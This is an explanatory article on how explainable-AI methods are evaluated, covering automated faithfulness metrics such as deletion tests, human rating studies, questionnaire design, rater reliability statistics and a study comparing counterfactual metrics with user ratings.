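# Human ratings as a basis for metrics of explanation quality in AI

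## What an explanation score measures

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of AI research that tries to explain to people why a model produced a particular output. Many current models are neural networks too large for anyone to trace a decision through their parameters, so researchers have written many explainers, which are methods that produce explanations for a model. Two explainers can produce contradictory explanations of the same prediction, so anyone choosing between them needs a way to score explanations. The usual choice is an automated metric, a number that a computer calculates without anyone judging the explanation. Another approach builds a metric from human ratings, which are the scores people give explanations in answer to a stated question.

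This approach has no settled name. "Human-augmented feedback scoring" describes it well enough but is not an established term. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025) uses "human-side metrics", *Mean Opinion Score as a New Metric for User-Evaluation of XAI Methods* (Yu, Benois-Pineau and colleagues, 2024) uses "user-centric", and other papers use "human-aligned" or "perceptual".

### Kinds of explanation

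*A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2021) separates global explanations, which cover a model's whole logic, from local ones, which cover a single decision. Four forms of local explanation come up often.

A saliency map is a heatmap that marks the parts of an image said to have driven the prediction. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) shows one for a photograph of sheep in which an image classifier also detected a cow. The map for "cow" highlights the one black sheep.

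Feature weights serve the same purpose for tables and text, giving each input a number for how far it pushed the output up or down. For a loan model, the weights might be "income +0.4, missed payments −0.6". A counterfactual explanation describes how the input would have to differ for the model to give another output, for example "with an income of 42,000 instead of 35,000, the model would have approved the loan". A free-text explanation is a sentence or two in ordinary language, such as "the model declined the loan because the applicant missed two payments last year".

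### The snow classifier and the deletion test

A well-known experiment in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the paper that introduced the LIME explainer, shows why scoring explanations matters. The experimenters deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further images, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, whatever the animal looked like.

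They then showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight predictions were right, but the classifier had missed a wolf without snow and mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf. Before seeing explanations, 10 students trusted the model, and 12 mentioned the snow or background as something it might be using. After seeing explanations of the same predictions, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow. Some of that change may come from looking at the same pictures twice, since no group looked again without explanations. Still, the shift is large, and the explanations made the model look less reliable.

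Suppose two explainers produce different maps for a correctly labelled image of a wolf, one marking the snow and the other marking the animal. Petsiuk and colleagues proposed the deletion test, which can compare the maps without a human judge. A program removes parts of the image, from most to least important according to the map, and records the model's probability for the predicted class after each step. If the map marks what the model relies on, the probability should drop sharply early in the test.

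Here is the calculation with invented numbers, for an image cut into four equal patches.

| Share of image removed | Probability of "wolf", snow map's order | Probability of "wolf", animal map's order |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 25% | 0.40 (front snow) | 0.85 (head) |
| 50% | 0.15 (rear snow) | 0.80 (body) |
| 75% | 0.10 (head) | 0.35 (front snow) |
| 100% | 0.10 (body) | 0.10 (rear snow) |

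The score is the area under each column's curve, calculated by averaging each pair of neighbouring values, adding the averages and multiplying by the step width of 0.25. The snow map scores 0.25 × (0.65 + 0.275 + 0.125 + 0.10), or about 0.29. The animal map scores 0.25 × (0.875 + 0.825 + 0.575 + 0.225), or about 0.63. Lower is better, so the snow map's score is much better. The companion insertion test starts from an empty or blurred image and restores the most important parts first, so a higher area is better. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) combines the two tests into a single number by subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area.

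The weak point is the removal step, because a program can only remove pixels from an image by replacing them with something else. White patches would be a poor choice for the snow classifier, which treats a light background as a sign of a wolf.

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ran the deletion test on more than 15 explainers with over 2,000 images and found that the ranking of the explainers changed with the value used to replace deleted pixels. They also proved that this problem exists even for a simple linear model, where one group of explainers is optimal if the test replaces pixels with zeros and a different group is optimal if it adds random noise.

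Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, found something similar with a classifier of breast MRI scans. When they blacked out patches, the best explainer scored 0.346 and a random ordering scored 0.355. When they instead excluded the patches from the network's computation, the best explainers scored 0.336 and the random ordering 0.512. They think the first gap is probably so small because blacked-out scans are unlike anything in the model's training data, so its confidence falls whichever patches are removed first. A deletion score is therefore evidence about what a model relies on when the input is damaged in one particular way.

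Other automated metrics measure properties such as stability and sparsity. Stability is the degree to which similar inputs with similar outputs receive similar explanations. Sparsity is how few features an explanation involves, so a counterfactual that changes only income is sparser than one that changes income, age and address.

*Explainability in Focus*, a report by Stumpf, Teso and Daly on a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany, includes a talk by Timo Speith, who had reviewed 160 publications and counted nearly 250 properties proposed for evaluating XAI systems. The count was preliminary, and Speith pointed out that many of the terms overlap or are synonyms, so there are fewer distinct ideas. But some of the disagreement is real, because people want different things from an explanation. *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (Gilpin, Paley and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a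 self-driving car that hits a wall to avoid a pedestrian. A developer wants to know how the car interpreted its sensor data, the passenger wants to know that it was avoiding a person, and a court wants to know who is responsible. It is hard to see how a single score could grade the explanations for all of them.

### Faithful, convincing, useful, satisfying

Four of these properties matter most for human ratings, and the wolf example shows that an explanation can do well on one and poorly on another. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model relied on. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a person, whether or not it is faithful. Simulatability is how well a person who has seen explanations can predict the model's outputs. Satisfaction is how content a person says they are with the explanation.

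The snow map is faithful, but raters may well prefer the unfaithful animal map, because a wolf detector ought to rely on the animal. This is a supposition, since the LIME experiment did not ask the students to rate the maps. Someone who studied a few snow maps could predict that the classifier will label a husky in snow a wolf, while someone who studied animal maps would get that case wrong, perhaps with more confidence and satisfaction.

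Medical imaging provides less artificial cases. Gilpin and colleagues mention saliency maps of cancer images that highlight the name of the hospital. Such a map is faithful to the model, and the fault lies in the model. Conversely, Poolpol and colleagues show a malignant scan on which every class-specific explainer they tried highlighted the lesion, as a radiologist would hope, but their deletion and insertion scores differed substantially.

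Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue against measuring faithfulness by asking people. To judge whether an explanation matches the model's reasoning, a person would have to know that reasoning already, and would then not need the explanation. People can judge only whether the explanation looks right to them, which is its plausibility. The same objection applies to human-made answer keys, because an answer key records what the model *should* have used, and a good explainer has to work for wrong predictions as well as right ones. Jacovi and Goldberg consider it dangerous to confuse plausibility with faithfulness, and give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the model reached the prediction.

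The argument has one clear exception, which is a model built so that people know what it relies on. The LIME experimenters planted a shortcut in their wolf classifier and checked that the classifier used it. In another experiment in the same paper, they trained simple models that used at most ten features for any prediction, then counted how many of those features each explainer recovered. LIME found over 90%. A person can mark an explanation of such a model as faithful or unfaithful. But people don't have this knowledge of the large networks they most want explained. For those networks, Jacovi and Goldberg seem right to conclude that a rating by eye measures plausibility, even when the question uses the word "faithful".

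Settling for plausibility can also do harm. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) takes the distinction further. It equates plausibility with persuasiveness and calls the pursuit of it in AI explanations an ethical issue. Gilpin and colleagues say that people are easily persuaded, citing 1978 work by the psychologist Ellen Langer in which people were satisfied with empty information if it had the grammatical form of an explanation.

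### What people can contribute

Ratings of explanations depend on the instructions as well as the raters. Yu and colleagues asked participants to grade saliency maps from "bad" to "excellent". When the model's label is correct, they told participants to grade a map as bad if it misses the relevant pixels. When the label is wrong, a map that highlights pixels outside the true object counts as good. A map that highlights the snow is therefore bad for a wolf in snow, which the classifier labels correctly, and good for a husky in snow, which it mislabels. The classifier relied on the snow both times, and the two maps are equally faithful.

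People can also mark the correct answer in advance, without seeing an explanation. *Explanation Alignment*, by Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan, compares each saliency map with the region that a person considers important and averages the agreement over a dataset. It uses two measures of agreement. Intersection over union divides the number of pixels in both regions by the number in either, so it runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical regions. The pointing game measures only whether the map's most important point falls inside the human region.

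One test used images of handwritten digits with a small coloured square in the corner. One model was trained on images where the colour indicated the digit, and the other on images where the colour was random. Both models were over 98% accurate on test images where the colour still matched the digit. The most important point fell on the digit in 69.9% of images for the model trained with random colours and in 4.8% for the model that could use the colour as a shortcut.

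That result exposes a bad model, provided the maps are faithful. The same comparison can mislead when used to test the explainer. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises cars partly by the road beneath them. A map that correctly marks the road scores lower against a box drawn around the car. Low overlap can thus mean a poor explainer or a poor model. High overlap is also inconclusive. Akter et al. (2026) point out in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* that better overlap with a tumour does not by itself show that a classifier relies on the tumour more.

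A third option is to measure how well people do a task with the explanation in front of them. They might predict the model's next output or, as in another of the LIME experiments, pick which of two text classifiers would work better in the real world. Performance is harder to fake than a favourable opinion, but Jacovi and Goldberg warn that it can also mislead. They imagine an explainer that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon come to trust the nicer-looking explanations and would make better decisions, without learning anything true about how the model works.

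Human studies of any kind are rare. The 2025 review *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* reports the figure in its title and does not count comparisons with human labels as validation.

### From ratings to a metric

The simplest way to turn ratings into a metric is to average them. Yu and colleagues borrowed the mean opinion score from research on picture quality. If raters give a map 3, 4 and 5, its score is 4. They collected scores for 900 maps from 31 participants. An average means little if the raters disagree widely, and it exists only for explanations that people have already rated.

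Researchers score new explanations by training a model on the collected ratings to predict how people would rate them. The prediction is called a learned score. In PASTA, as *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* describes it, a large pretrained network turns each explanation into a list of numbers, and a small final layer converts those numbers into a predicted rating. A learned score takes little compute, but it measures whatever the ratings measured. If raters prefer the animal map, a model that predicts their ratings well will also score that map higher.

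Another option is therefore to combine ratings with automated metrics, so that an explanation has to do well on both. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* does this, on the grounds that PASTA covers only the human side of quality. For the wolf photograph, a combined score would weigh a good deletion result for the snow map against a possibly poor rating, and the weighting would determine which map scores higher.

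Rank correlation is one of three statistics that recur in the literature for checking these metrics against human ratings. It measures how closely two scores agree on the order of a set of explanations. It is 1 for identical orders, 0 for no relation and −1 for exactly reversed orders. The most common version is Spearman's.

R² measures how close predicted ratings come to the real ones. It is the share of the variation in ratings that the predictions account for. An R² of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average rating. Suppose three explanations have ratings of 2, 3 and 4, and a learned score predicts 2.5, 3 and 3.5. The squared errors add up to 0.5, the squared distances of the ratings from their average add up to 2, and R² is 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75. A metric can be good at ranking explanations but useless for deciding whether one of them is good enough. For example,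 predictions of 4, 4.5 and 5 would have the same rank correlation of 1 as the first set, but their R² would be about −2.6 because they are far too high.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, applies when the human verdict is binary, such as "acceptable" or "not acceptable". It is the probability that a randomly chosen acceptable explanation scores higher than a randomly chosen unacceptable one, with ties counting as half. If two acceptable explanations score 0.9 and 0.5 and two unacceptable ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the acceptable explanation scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5. A higher AUROC is better, unlike the area under the deletion curve, an unrelated measure for which lower is better.

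## How to collect ratings of explanations

Individual raters can make mistakes or guess, which adds noise that averaging reduces. The task can also bias all the raters in the same direction, in which case adding raters makes the average more precise but no less biased. Task design matters most for these shared errors, and the first design choice is how to word the question.

### What to ask

In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), 166 online shoppers compared two explanations of why an AI system had called a product review fake or genuine. One highlighted words in the review, and the other was a short list of reasons in plain English, written by ChatGPT. Thirteen questions covered understandability, satisfaction, trust, decision support, persuasiveness and mental effort.

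Ratings of five of the six qualities overlapped heavily. Satisfaction and understandability correlated at about 0.99, and decision support and trust at about 0.96. Only mental effort was distinct, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.35. The paper compares the overlap to a halo effect, in which a general impression of something influences the answers to every specific question about it. The high ratings for trust and for understandability are therefore largely the same finding.

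One of the understandability questions was which explanation made the AI's decision-making more transparent. Across these questions, the shoppers favoured the list of reasons by an average of 1.31 on a scale from −2 to +2. But the researchers had built the ChatGPT prompt around the cues people use to spot fake reviews, and did not aim to mirror the model's internal mechanism. The shoppers had no way to check whether the reasons matched that mechanism, which is the problem Jacovi and Goldberg describe.

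Asking people how well they understand a system has a similar weakness. In *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026), 200 people predicted the outputs of a classifier that labels the sentiment of a text. Adding explanations changed how predictable they found the classifier but not how often they predicted it correctly. Making the classifier more random lowered their accuracy, but they did not find it less predictable. Stumpf and colleagues therefore recommend measuring both reported and actual understanding. They also suggest asking people how confident they are in each answer, and analysing each question separately instead of adding the answers up.

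### Grades or comparisons

A rater can grade one explanation at a time or choose between two. Grades are simpler to collect, but each rater has to supply a standard, and raters who see only one version have little to compare it with. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) reports a study in which one group received no explanations, another received "placebic" explanations with no useful content, and a third received explanations they could act on. The groups did not differ significantly in their satisfaction with the AI agent or in how much explanatory power they attributed to its explanations. With only 29 to 35 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference, though one would hope for a large difference between a useful explanation and none.

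*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) also reports similar grades for different versions of its explanations. It suggests this may be because each participant graded only one version and did not rank the versions against each other.

Comparisons bring out differences more strongly, as the shoppers' clear preference shows. But a comparison cannot reveal that both explanations are poor. It can also be hard to tell why raters preferred one explanation, since the two formats in the shopping study differed in layout and length as well as content. There may also be too many pairs to compare. Yu and colleagues' 900 saliency maps would make 404,550 pairs, so a study of that size could compare only a small sample, such as maps of the same image.

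Comparisons therefore suit a choice between explainers. Grades are necessary when the question is whether an explanation is good enough to show anyone.

### Who rates, and what they see

In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) ask researchers and users to judge different things. Researchers who did not build the system use a checklist to judge whether its explanations are clear and precise. Users rate their satisfaction with the explanations after working with the system. An outside researcher may approve an explanation that doesn't help users achieve their goals.

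*Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) cites an earlier review, which concluded that satisfaction ratings are more useful from experts because lay people's satisfaction may not represent an explanation's quality. That is a reason to distrust lay ratings of correctness, but experts are poor substitutes when the explanation is for someone else. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a loan refusal that cites the applicant's low "income" and "character". The applicant will understand "income" but may not know what "character" means. A data scientist at the bank, who knows how "character" is calculated, could easily overlook the problem.

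One remedy is to recruit people who resemble the eventual users. To test explanations of a welfare system, *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality* (Wijekoon, Wiratunga and colleagues, 2024) looked for people over 30 in households of three or more, living in social or affordable rented housing, and mostly out of work or in part-time jobs. These participants were still playing a role, since none had a real application at stake.

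Raters also need to know which prediction the explanation belongs to, because a map for "wolf" and a map for "husky" show evidence for different classes. It is less clear whether raters should see the true label. Without it, they cannot follow instructions like those of Yu and colleagues, which depend on whether the classifier was right, but seeing it may lead them to mark down explanations simply because the prediction was wrong. Judgments of the explanation also affect judgments of the classifier. Schuff and colleagues cite an image-classification study in which implausible explanations led people to underestimate the classifier's accuracy. Reporting ratings for correct and incorrect predictions separately is an easy precaution. Showing the label to a random half of the raters would directly measure its effect on ratings.

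### Briefing, attention and order

Raters can all misunderstand a question in the same way. Rossberg and colleagues tested a draft questionnaire on 89 people, who complained most often about long statements and difficult vocabulary. The researchers reworded several statements and dropped three. On the advice of experts, they also put definitions of words such as "feature" and "outcome" at the top of the questionnaire.

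Hoffman and colleagues' draft questionnaire had one item on which agreement counted against the explanation: "contains irrelevant details". They removed it because many reviewers found it confusing. Without it, someone who agrees with every statement without reading gives every explanation the highest score. Such answers also make a questionnaire look more consistent, because all the items receive the same reply.

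Attention checks are meant to catch these people. Rossberg and colleagues inserted an item that told participants to select "Neutral", and discarded a participant's answers only for the feature on which they failed it. This removed 19 of 2,160 responses in the half of the data used to build the scale. The shopping study had a check in each of its six rounds and excluded anyone who failed even one, which removed 26 of 192 people. The stricter rule is not obviously better, because it may remove many good raters along with the bad ones. If a conscientious person fails 2% of checks, their chance of failing at least one of six is 1 − 0.98⁶, or 11%.

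The order in which raters see explanations can also affect their ratings. The first explanations may set their standard, and they may be tired by the last. If one explainer's maps always come last, that tiredness could lower its ratings. Randomizing the order turns this bias into noise. Rossberg and colleagues shuffled both the statements and the features as a precaution, but they had no fixed-order group, so their study doesn't show how large the bias would have been without shuffling.

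### Published questionnaires

Hoffman and colleagues' Explanation Satisfaction Scale has eight statements, each with five possible answers from "I disagree strongly" to "I agree strongly". One is "This explanation of how the [software, algorithm, tool] works has sufficient detail". Another is about whether the explanation helps the user judge when to trust the system and when not to.

The evidence for this scale is weaker than its wide use suggests. At a meeting of the XAI programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, 35 practitioners judged whether each draft statement was essential, useful or unnecessary. The average agreement score was 0.60 among computer scientists but 0.43 among those with doctorates, below the minimum of 0.50 that Hoffman and colleagues cite. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how strongly the answers to a scale's statements correlate, was 0.86, above the usual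 minimum of 0.7.

Hoffman and colleagues then tested whether the scale separates good explanations from bad ones. Eight volunteers rated good and bad explanations of cruise control, hurricane forecasting and phone navigation. The bad versions contained some false statements. The good versions scored higher, but the difference was not significant at the usual 5% level. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that the scale is valid, but eight raters are too few to establish that. None of the explanations came from an explainer applied to a trained model.

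Researchers continue to adapt the scale. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) uses the phrase "how the trained model works", and *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) uses "how the machine learner works". All three wordings concern a whole system, so they are not well suited to rating a saliency map of one photograph.

*Measuring the Quality of Explanations* (Holzinger, Carrington and Müller, 2019) proposed the System Causability Scale. The paper defines "causability" as how well an explanation gives its user a causal understanding, in terms of effectiveness, efficiency and user satisfaction. The scale has ten statements, including "I did not find inconsistencies between explanations" and "I could change the level of detail on demand". The second statement makes sense for interactive software but not for a printed heatmap. Users rate each statement from 1 to 5, and the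 score is the sum of the ratings divided by 50.

In Holzinger and colleagues' only trial, one doctor rated one tool, which estimates a patient's risk of heart disease. The ratings added up to 43, for a score of 0.86. This example shows how to calculate the score but does not validate the questionnaire. They modelled it on the System Usability Scale, an established test of user interfaces, but the validation of that scale does not extend to theirs. *Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users* (2025) reports that experts who reviewed an Italian translation rejected the eighth statement, and that three others needed rewording.

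Scores on the causability scale are hard to interpret. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* gives 0.68 as an average result. That number probably comes from the usability scale, where 68 out of 100 is average, since Holzinger and colleagues give no average for their causability scale. The two scales are also scored differently. Neutral answers throughout give 50 on the usability scale and 0.60 on the causability scale, and a usability score of 68 is equivalent to a causability score of about 0.74.

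Three newer scales have better evidence to support them. One of them, Wijekoon and colleagues' XEQ, has 18 statements about a whole series of explanations, such as a conversation with a chatbot. Thirteen experts helped to select the statements, and 238 people then rated either a good version of a system or a deliberately poor one. The good version averaged 71 out of 90 and the poor one 58, and alpha was 0.96.

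Schuff and colleagues' scale has six statements about how predictable a system feels, chosen from 60 candidates and validated with 200 people. Rossberg and colleagues recruited 1,440 people for a scale of how well people think they understand a model's input features, before they have any explanation to rate.

The best-validated scales are for rating conversations, systems and input features, while a metric needs thousands of quick grades for single explanations. The metric's designers will probably have to write their own question. Schuff and colleagues warn that a single question gives no way to estimate how closely its answers track the quality of interest. Their advice implies a compromise in which designers could try several questions on a small sample and keep one whose answers track the rest.

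### Measuring agreement between raters

A high alpha means that one person's answers to different statements agree. It does not mean that two people agree about an explanation. For that, researchers use the intraclass correlation (ICC), which estimates reliability, the share of the variation in ratings that reflects differences between explanations. In its simplest form,

ICC = (B − W) / (B + (k − 1) × W)

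where k is the number of raters per explanation, W is the average variance among ratings of the same explanation, and B is k times the variance of the explanations' average ratings.

Suppose three raters give one map 5, 4 and 3, another map 4, 3 and 2, and a third map 3, 2 and 1. The ratings of each map have a variance of 1, so W is 1. The maps' average ratings are 4, 3 and 2, which also have a variance of 1, so B is 3. The ICC is (3 − 1) / (3 + 2), or 0.4.

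That may seem harsh, because the raters agree perfectly about the order of the maps and differ only in how strict they are. Another form of the ICC measures consistency and ignores such constant differences, so it would give 1. It is the right choice if every rater grades every explanation. If different people grade different explanations, the form that counts these differences is safer, because a map could score badly just from having a strict rater.

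Weighted kappa compares two raters who use the same ordered categories. It is 1 minus the ratio of their actual disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each grade. The weights set how much more a large disagreement counts than a small one. The first two raters above gave 5, 4, 3 and 4, 3, 2. If the weights are the squared distances between grades, their actual disagreement averages 1 and the disagreement expected by chance is 2.33, so kappa is 0.57. With plain distances, kappa is 0.18. Without weights, every mismatch counts the same, and kappa is −0.29. The same grades can therefore appear to show fair agreement or none, depending on the weights, so a kappa is hard to interpret unless the paper also states them.

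### How many raters a score needs

Averaging helps because the raters' errors partly cancel. Set the total variance of a single rating to 1 and call its reliability ρ. The explanations account for ρ of the variance and noise for the remaining 1 − ρ. Averaging k independent raters leaves the first part alone and divides the second by k. The reliability of the average is therefore ρ / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k), which rearranges to the Spearman-Brown formula:

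reliability of the average = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Suppose that ρ, the reliability of a single rating, is only 0.10. Averaging the ratings of five people gives a reliability of 0.5/1.4, or 0.36, and averaging those of 24 people gives 2.4/3.3, or 0.73. Reaching 0.80 takes 36 raters for every explanation. If a clearer question raised ρ to 0.40, six would be enough, so improving the wording can be cheaper than recruiting more raters.

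Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, point out that many papers on language processing use averaged ratings but report only the reliability of a single rating. This understates the reliability of the data. In the example, a paper would report 0.10 for averages whose reliability is 0.73.

The formula assumes that the raters' errors are independent. If all of them prefer the map that highlights the wolf to the map that highlights the snow, averaging their ratings does not remove that preference. The average rating from 36 such raters would be a very reliable measure of plausibility, but not necessarily of whether the map shows what the model used.

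Noise also makes a metric seem to agree with people less than it does. The observed correlation is roughly the true correlation times the square root of the product of the two scores' reliabilities. A deletion score with fixed settings comes out the same every time, so its reliability is 1 and only the reliability of the ratings lowers the correlation. If the true correlation with human opinion is 0.5 and five raters give a reliability of 0.36, the observed correlation will be about 0.5 × √0.36, or 0.30. With 24 raters it would be about 0.43.

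Because the five-rater averages are noisy, even a learned score that matched every explanation's true rating would correlate with them at only 0.60, with an R² of about 0.36. A modest correlation may therefore be due as much to noise in the ratings as to flaws in the metric. But noise only shrinks a correlation towards zero, so it cannot explain a strong negative one. It also lowers the expected correlation of every metric tested on the same ratings by the same proportion, so the metrics' ranking stays roughly the same in a large sample.

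### Turning votes into one score

The rule for combining ratings can decide which explanation wins. In this invented example, five people grade three explanations of the same prediction.

| | Explanation A | Explanation B | Explanation C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Rater 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Rater 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Rater 4 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Rater 5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Mean | 3.2 | 3.0 | **3.4** |
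| Median | 3 | **4** | 3 |
| Mode | **5** | 4 | 3 |
| Pairwise wins, out of 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

C has the highest mean, B the highest median and A the highest mode. The mean uses all the information but treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5. Holzinger and colleagues warn that answers on an agreement scale have an order but not necessarily equal intervals. The median avoids that assumption but produces many ties on a five-point scale. The mode is the least stable, since A's is highest because two people gave it a 5, and one changed rating could undo that.

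The last row treats each person's grades as a set of comparisons. Rater 1, for instance, prefers A to B, A to C and B to C. The Bradley-Terry model assigns each explanation a strength and assumes that raters prefer explanation i to explanation j with probability sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ), so they should prefer an explanation with three times another's strength 75% of the time. Fitting the model means finding the strengths that best predict the comparisons.

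Here a majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, but the model gives all three equal strengths because it cannot represent a cycle. It is more useful on data without such cycles. A rater's strictness doesn't affect the results, and nobody has to judge every pair. But the strengths are only relative, so they don't show whether the top-ranked explanation is good.

### When raters disagree for a reason

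The Spearman-Brown formula treats all disagreement between raters as noise. But suppose raters 1 and 2 are developers and raters 4 and 5 are loan applicants. The developers give A an average of 5 and the applicants give it 1.5, so the overall mean of 3.2 is far from both. Ranking by overall mean also puts C first, although the developers rank it last. A learned score trained on such averages would favour explanations like C for everyone.

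Asking the same people again is one way to tell whether a rating reflects a slip or a real need, since a slip is unlikely to recur and a real need should. Wijekoon and colleagues had 35 students repeat the XEQ questionnaire after four weeks, and the intraclass correlation between the two sets of totals was 0.86. Yet in the full sample, a classifier trained on the answers correctly identified whether a person had seen the good or the poor version only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These results suggest that much of the disagreement came from stable differences between people. The comparison is rough, because the students were a small part of the sample and their totals were consistent partly because they had seen different versions.

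Raters can differ consistently just because some give higher marks to everything. Subtracting each rater's average from their ratings corrects for this, provided that everyone rates several explanations. If the remaining disagreement follows a known division, such as developers versus applicants, a separate score for each group is more informative than a joint average. This can require more raters, since each group needs enough for a reliable average. But scoring the groups separately removes some of the apparent noise, so each group may need fewer raters than the pooled reliability implies. A team that cannot recruit enough raters for separate groups can still publish the individual ratings with each rater's role, so that others can recalculate the scores for the groups they care about.

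## Automated metrics tested against human ratings

Researchers can test an automated metric by calculating it for explanations that people have already rated and checking how closely the scores match the ratings. A metric that matched closely could replace the raters. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) tested seven common metrics for counterfactual explanations this way in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, using ratings from 167 people.

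### Seven metrics for counterfactuals

| Metric | Calculation | A high value means that |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsity | Number of features that change | many features change |
| Proximity | Sum of the sizes of the changes, after rescaling the numerical features to a common range | the changes are large |
| Closeness | Average distance from the counterfactual to the five most similar training examples | it is unlike real cases |
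| Diversity | 1 minus the statistical overlap between two changed features, averaged over all pairs | the changed features are largely independent |
| Oracle score | Probability of the new class according to the model, times its probability according to a second model | both models agree on the new class |
| Trust score | Distance to the nearest other class, divided by distance to the new class | the counterfactual is much nearer to the new class than to any other |
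| Completeness | Share of the importance of the five most important features that belongs to features that change | the changes involve the features that mattered most |

The names "sparsity", "proximity" and "closeness" are confusing, because high sparsity means many changes and high proximity or closeness means a long distance. Completeness uses feature importance values from SHAP, an explainer that gives each feature a weight, so it partly measures how well two explainers agree.

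Suppose a bank's model rejects an applicant who earns 35,000 and wants to borrow 20,000. Counterfactual A raises the income to 42,000 and cuts the loan to 15,000. It changes two features, so its sparsity is 2. To calculate proximity, Liedeker and colleagues' method rescales each numerical feature to between −1 and 1. If incomes in the data range from 0 to 100,000 and loans from 0 to 50,000, the income change is 2 × 7,000/100,000, or 0.14, and the loan change is 2 × 5,000/50,000, or 0.20. Adding the two gives A a proximity of 0.34.

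Counterfactual B changes only the applicant's type of employer, from private to public, so its sparsity is 1. Its proximity is 2 because the data has a separate column of zeros and ones for each type of employer, and switching employers changes two of those columns by 1 each. A is better on proximity and B on sparsity, but neither metric measures how hard it is to change jobs.

### The counterfactual study

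Liedeker and colleagues trained a classifier on each of three public datasets. The first sorts mushrooms into edible and poisonous, the second assigns people to one of seven obesity levels from their habits and physical condition, and the third predicts heart disease from clinical measurements. They then used a single method to search for counterfactuals that were close to the original case and resembled typical members of the new class. The method found one for just under half of the 2,108 test cases.

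From these the researchers picked 85 counterfactuals with varied metric values: 30 for mushrooms, 30 for obesity and 25 for heart disease. Each participant rated 12 of them, which gave about 24 ratings per counterfactual. Participants answered the five questions on a four-point scale from "Definitely Yes" to "Definitely No", rating whether the predicted class was accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying.

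The answers to the five questions were highly consistent (Cronbach's alpha of 0.88), so the researchers averaged them into a combined rating. Some of that consistency may come from the halo effect seen in the shopping study. Also, the accuracy question is about the prediction rather than the explanation, so the combined rating partly reflects whether people believed the classifier.

The study used only counterfactuals for which the classifier did give the other output. A computer can check this against the model, so participants did not have to judge whether the counterfactuals were true. Their ratings are therefore less exposed to Jacovi and Goldberg's objection than ratings of saliency maps are. However, a true counterfactual can still draw attention away from the features that mattered most to the original decision.

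Across all 85 explanations, only the trust score correlated significantly with the combined rating, with a Pearson correlation of r = 0.307. Pearson correlation measures how closely two scores follow a straight line. The trust score accounts for about 9% of the variation in the ratings (r² = 0.09). The other six correlations were all weaker than 0.1.

These overall figures combine datasets with opposite patterns. On the mushroom data, sparsity, diversity, proximity and closeness had negative correlations with satisfaction, sufficiency of detail and the combined rating, ranging from −0.38 to −0.64. On the obesity data, diversity, the trust score and completeness had positive correlations with several ratings, ranging from 0.37 to 0.52. On the heart data, no correlations were significant. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred fewer and smaller changes for mushrooms but fuller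 explanations for obesity.

That reading assumes the researchers reversed the rating scale before calculating the correlations, since 1 meant "Definitely Yes" and 4 meant "Definitely No". The paper doesn't say that they did. If they didn't, every preference is reversed, and higher trust scores went with worse ratings. The correlations would be just as strong, and the one for diversity would still change sign between datasets.

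The researchers then tried to predict the ratings from several metrics at once. They fitted five types of model to each of the 127 possible combinations of the seven metrics. They used cross-validation, training each model on four fifths of the explanations, predicting the ratings of the rest, and repeating this until every rating had been predicted. Most models did worse than always predicting the mean rating. The average R² was −1.25 for linear regression and −0.47 for random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees and did best overall. For satisfaction on the heart data, the best random forest used three metrics and reached an R² of 0.33.

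### Small samples and similar explanations

With 25 to 30 explanations per dataset, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 and would often have missed weaker ones. Liedeker and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that a metric good enough to replace people would have produced a large effect. That is reasonable, but the heart results are still almost uninformative, because a correlation of zero among 25 explanations has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.4 to 0.4.

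The positive findings also warrant caution. The researchers compared seven metrics with six ratings on three datasets, and mention no correction for multiple comparisons. About six of these 126 tests would be significant at the 5% level by chance.

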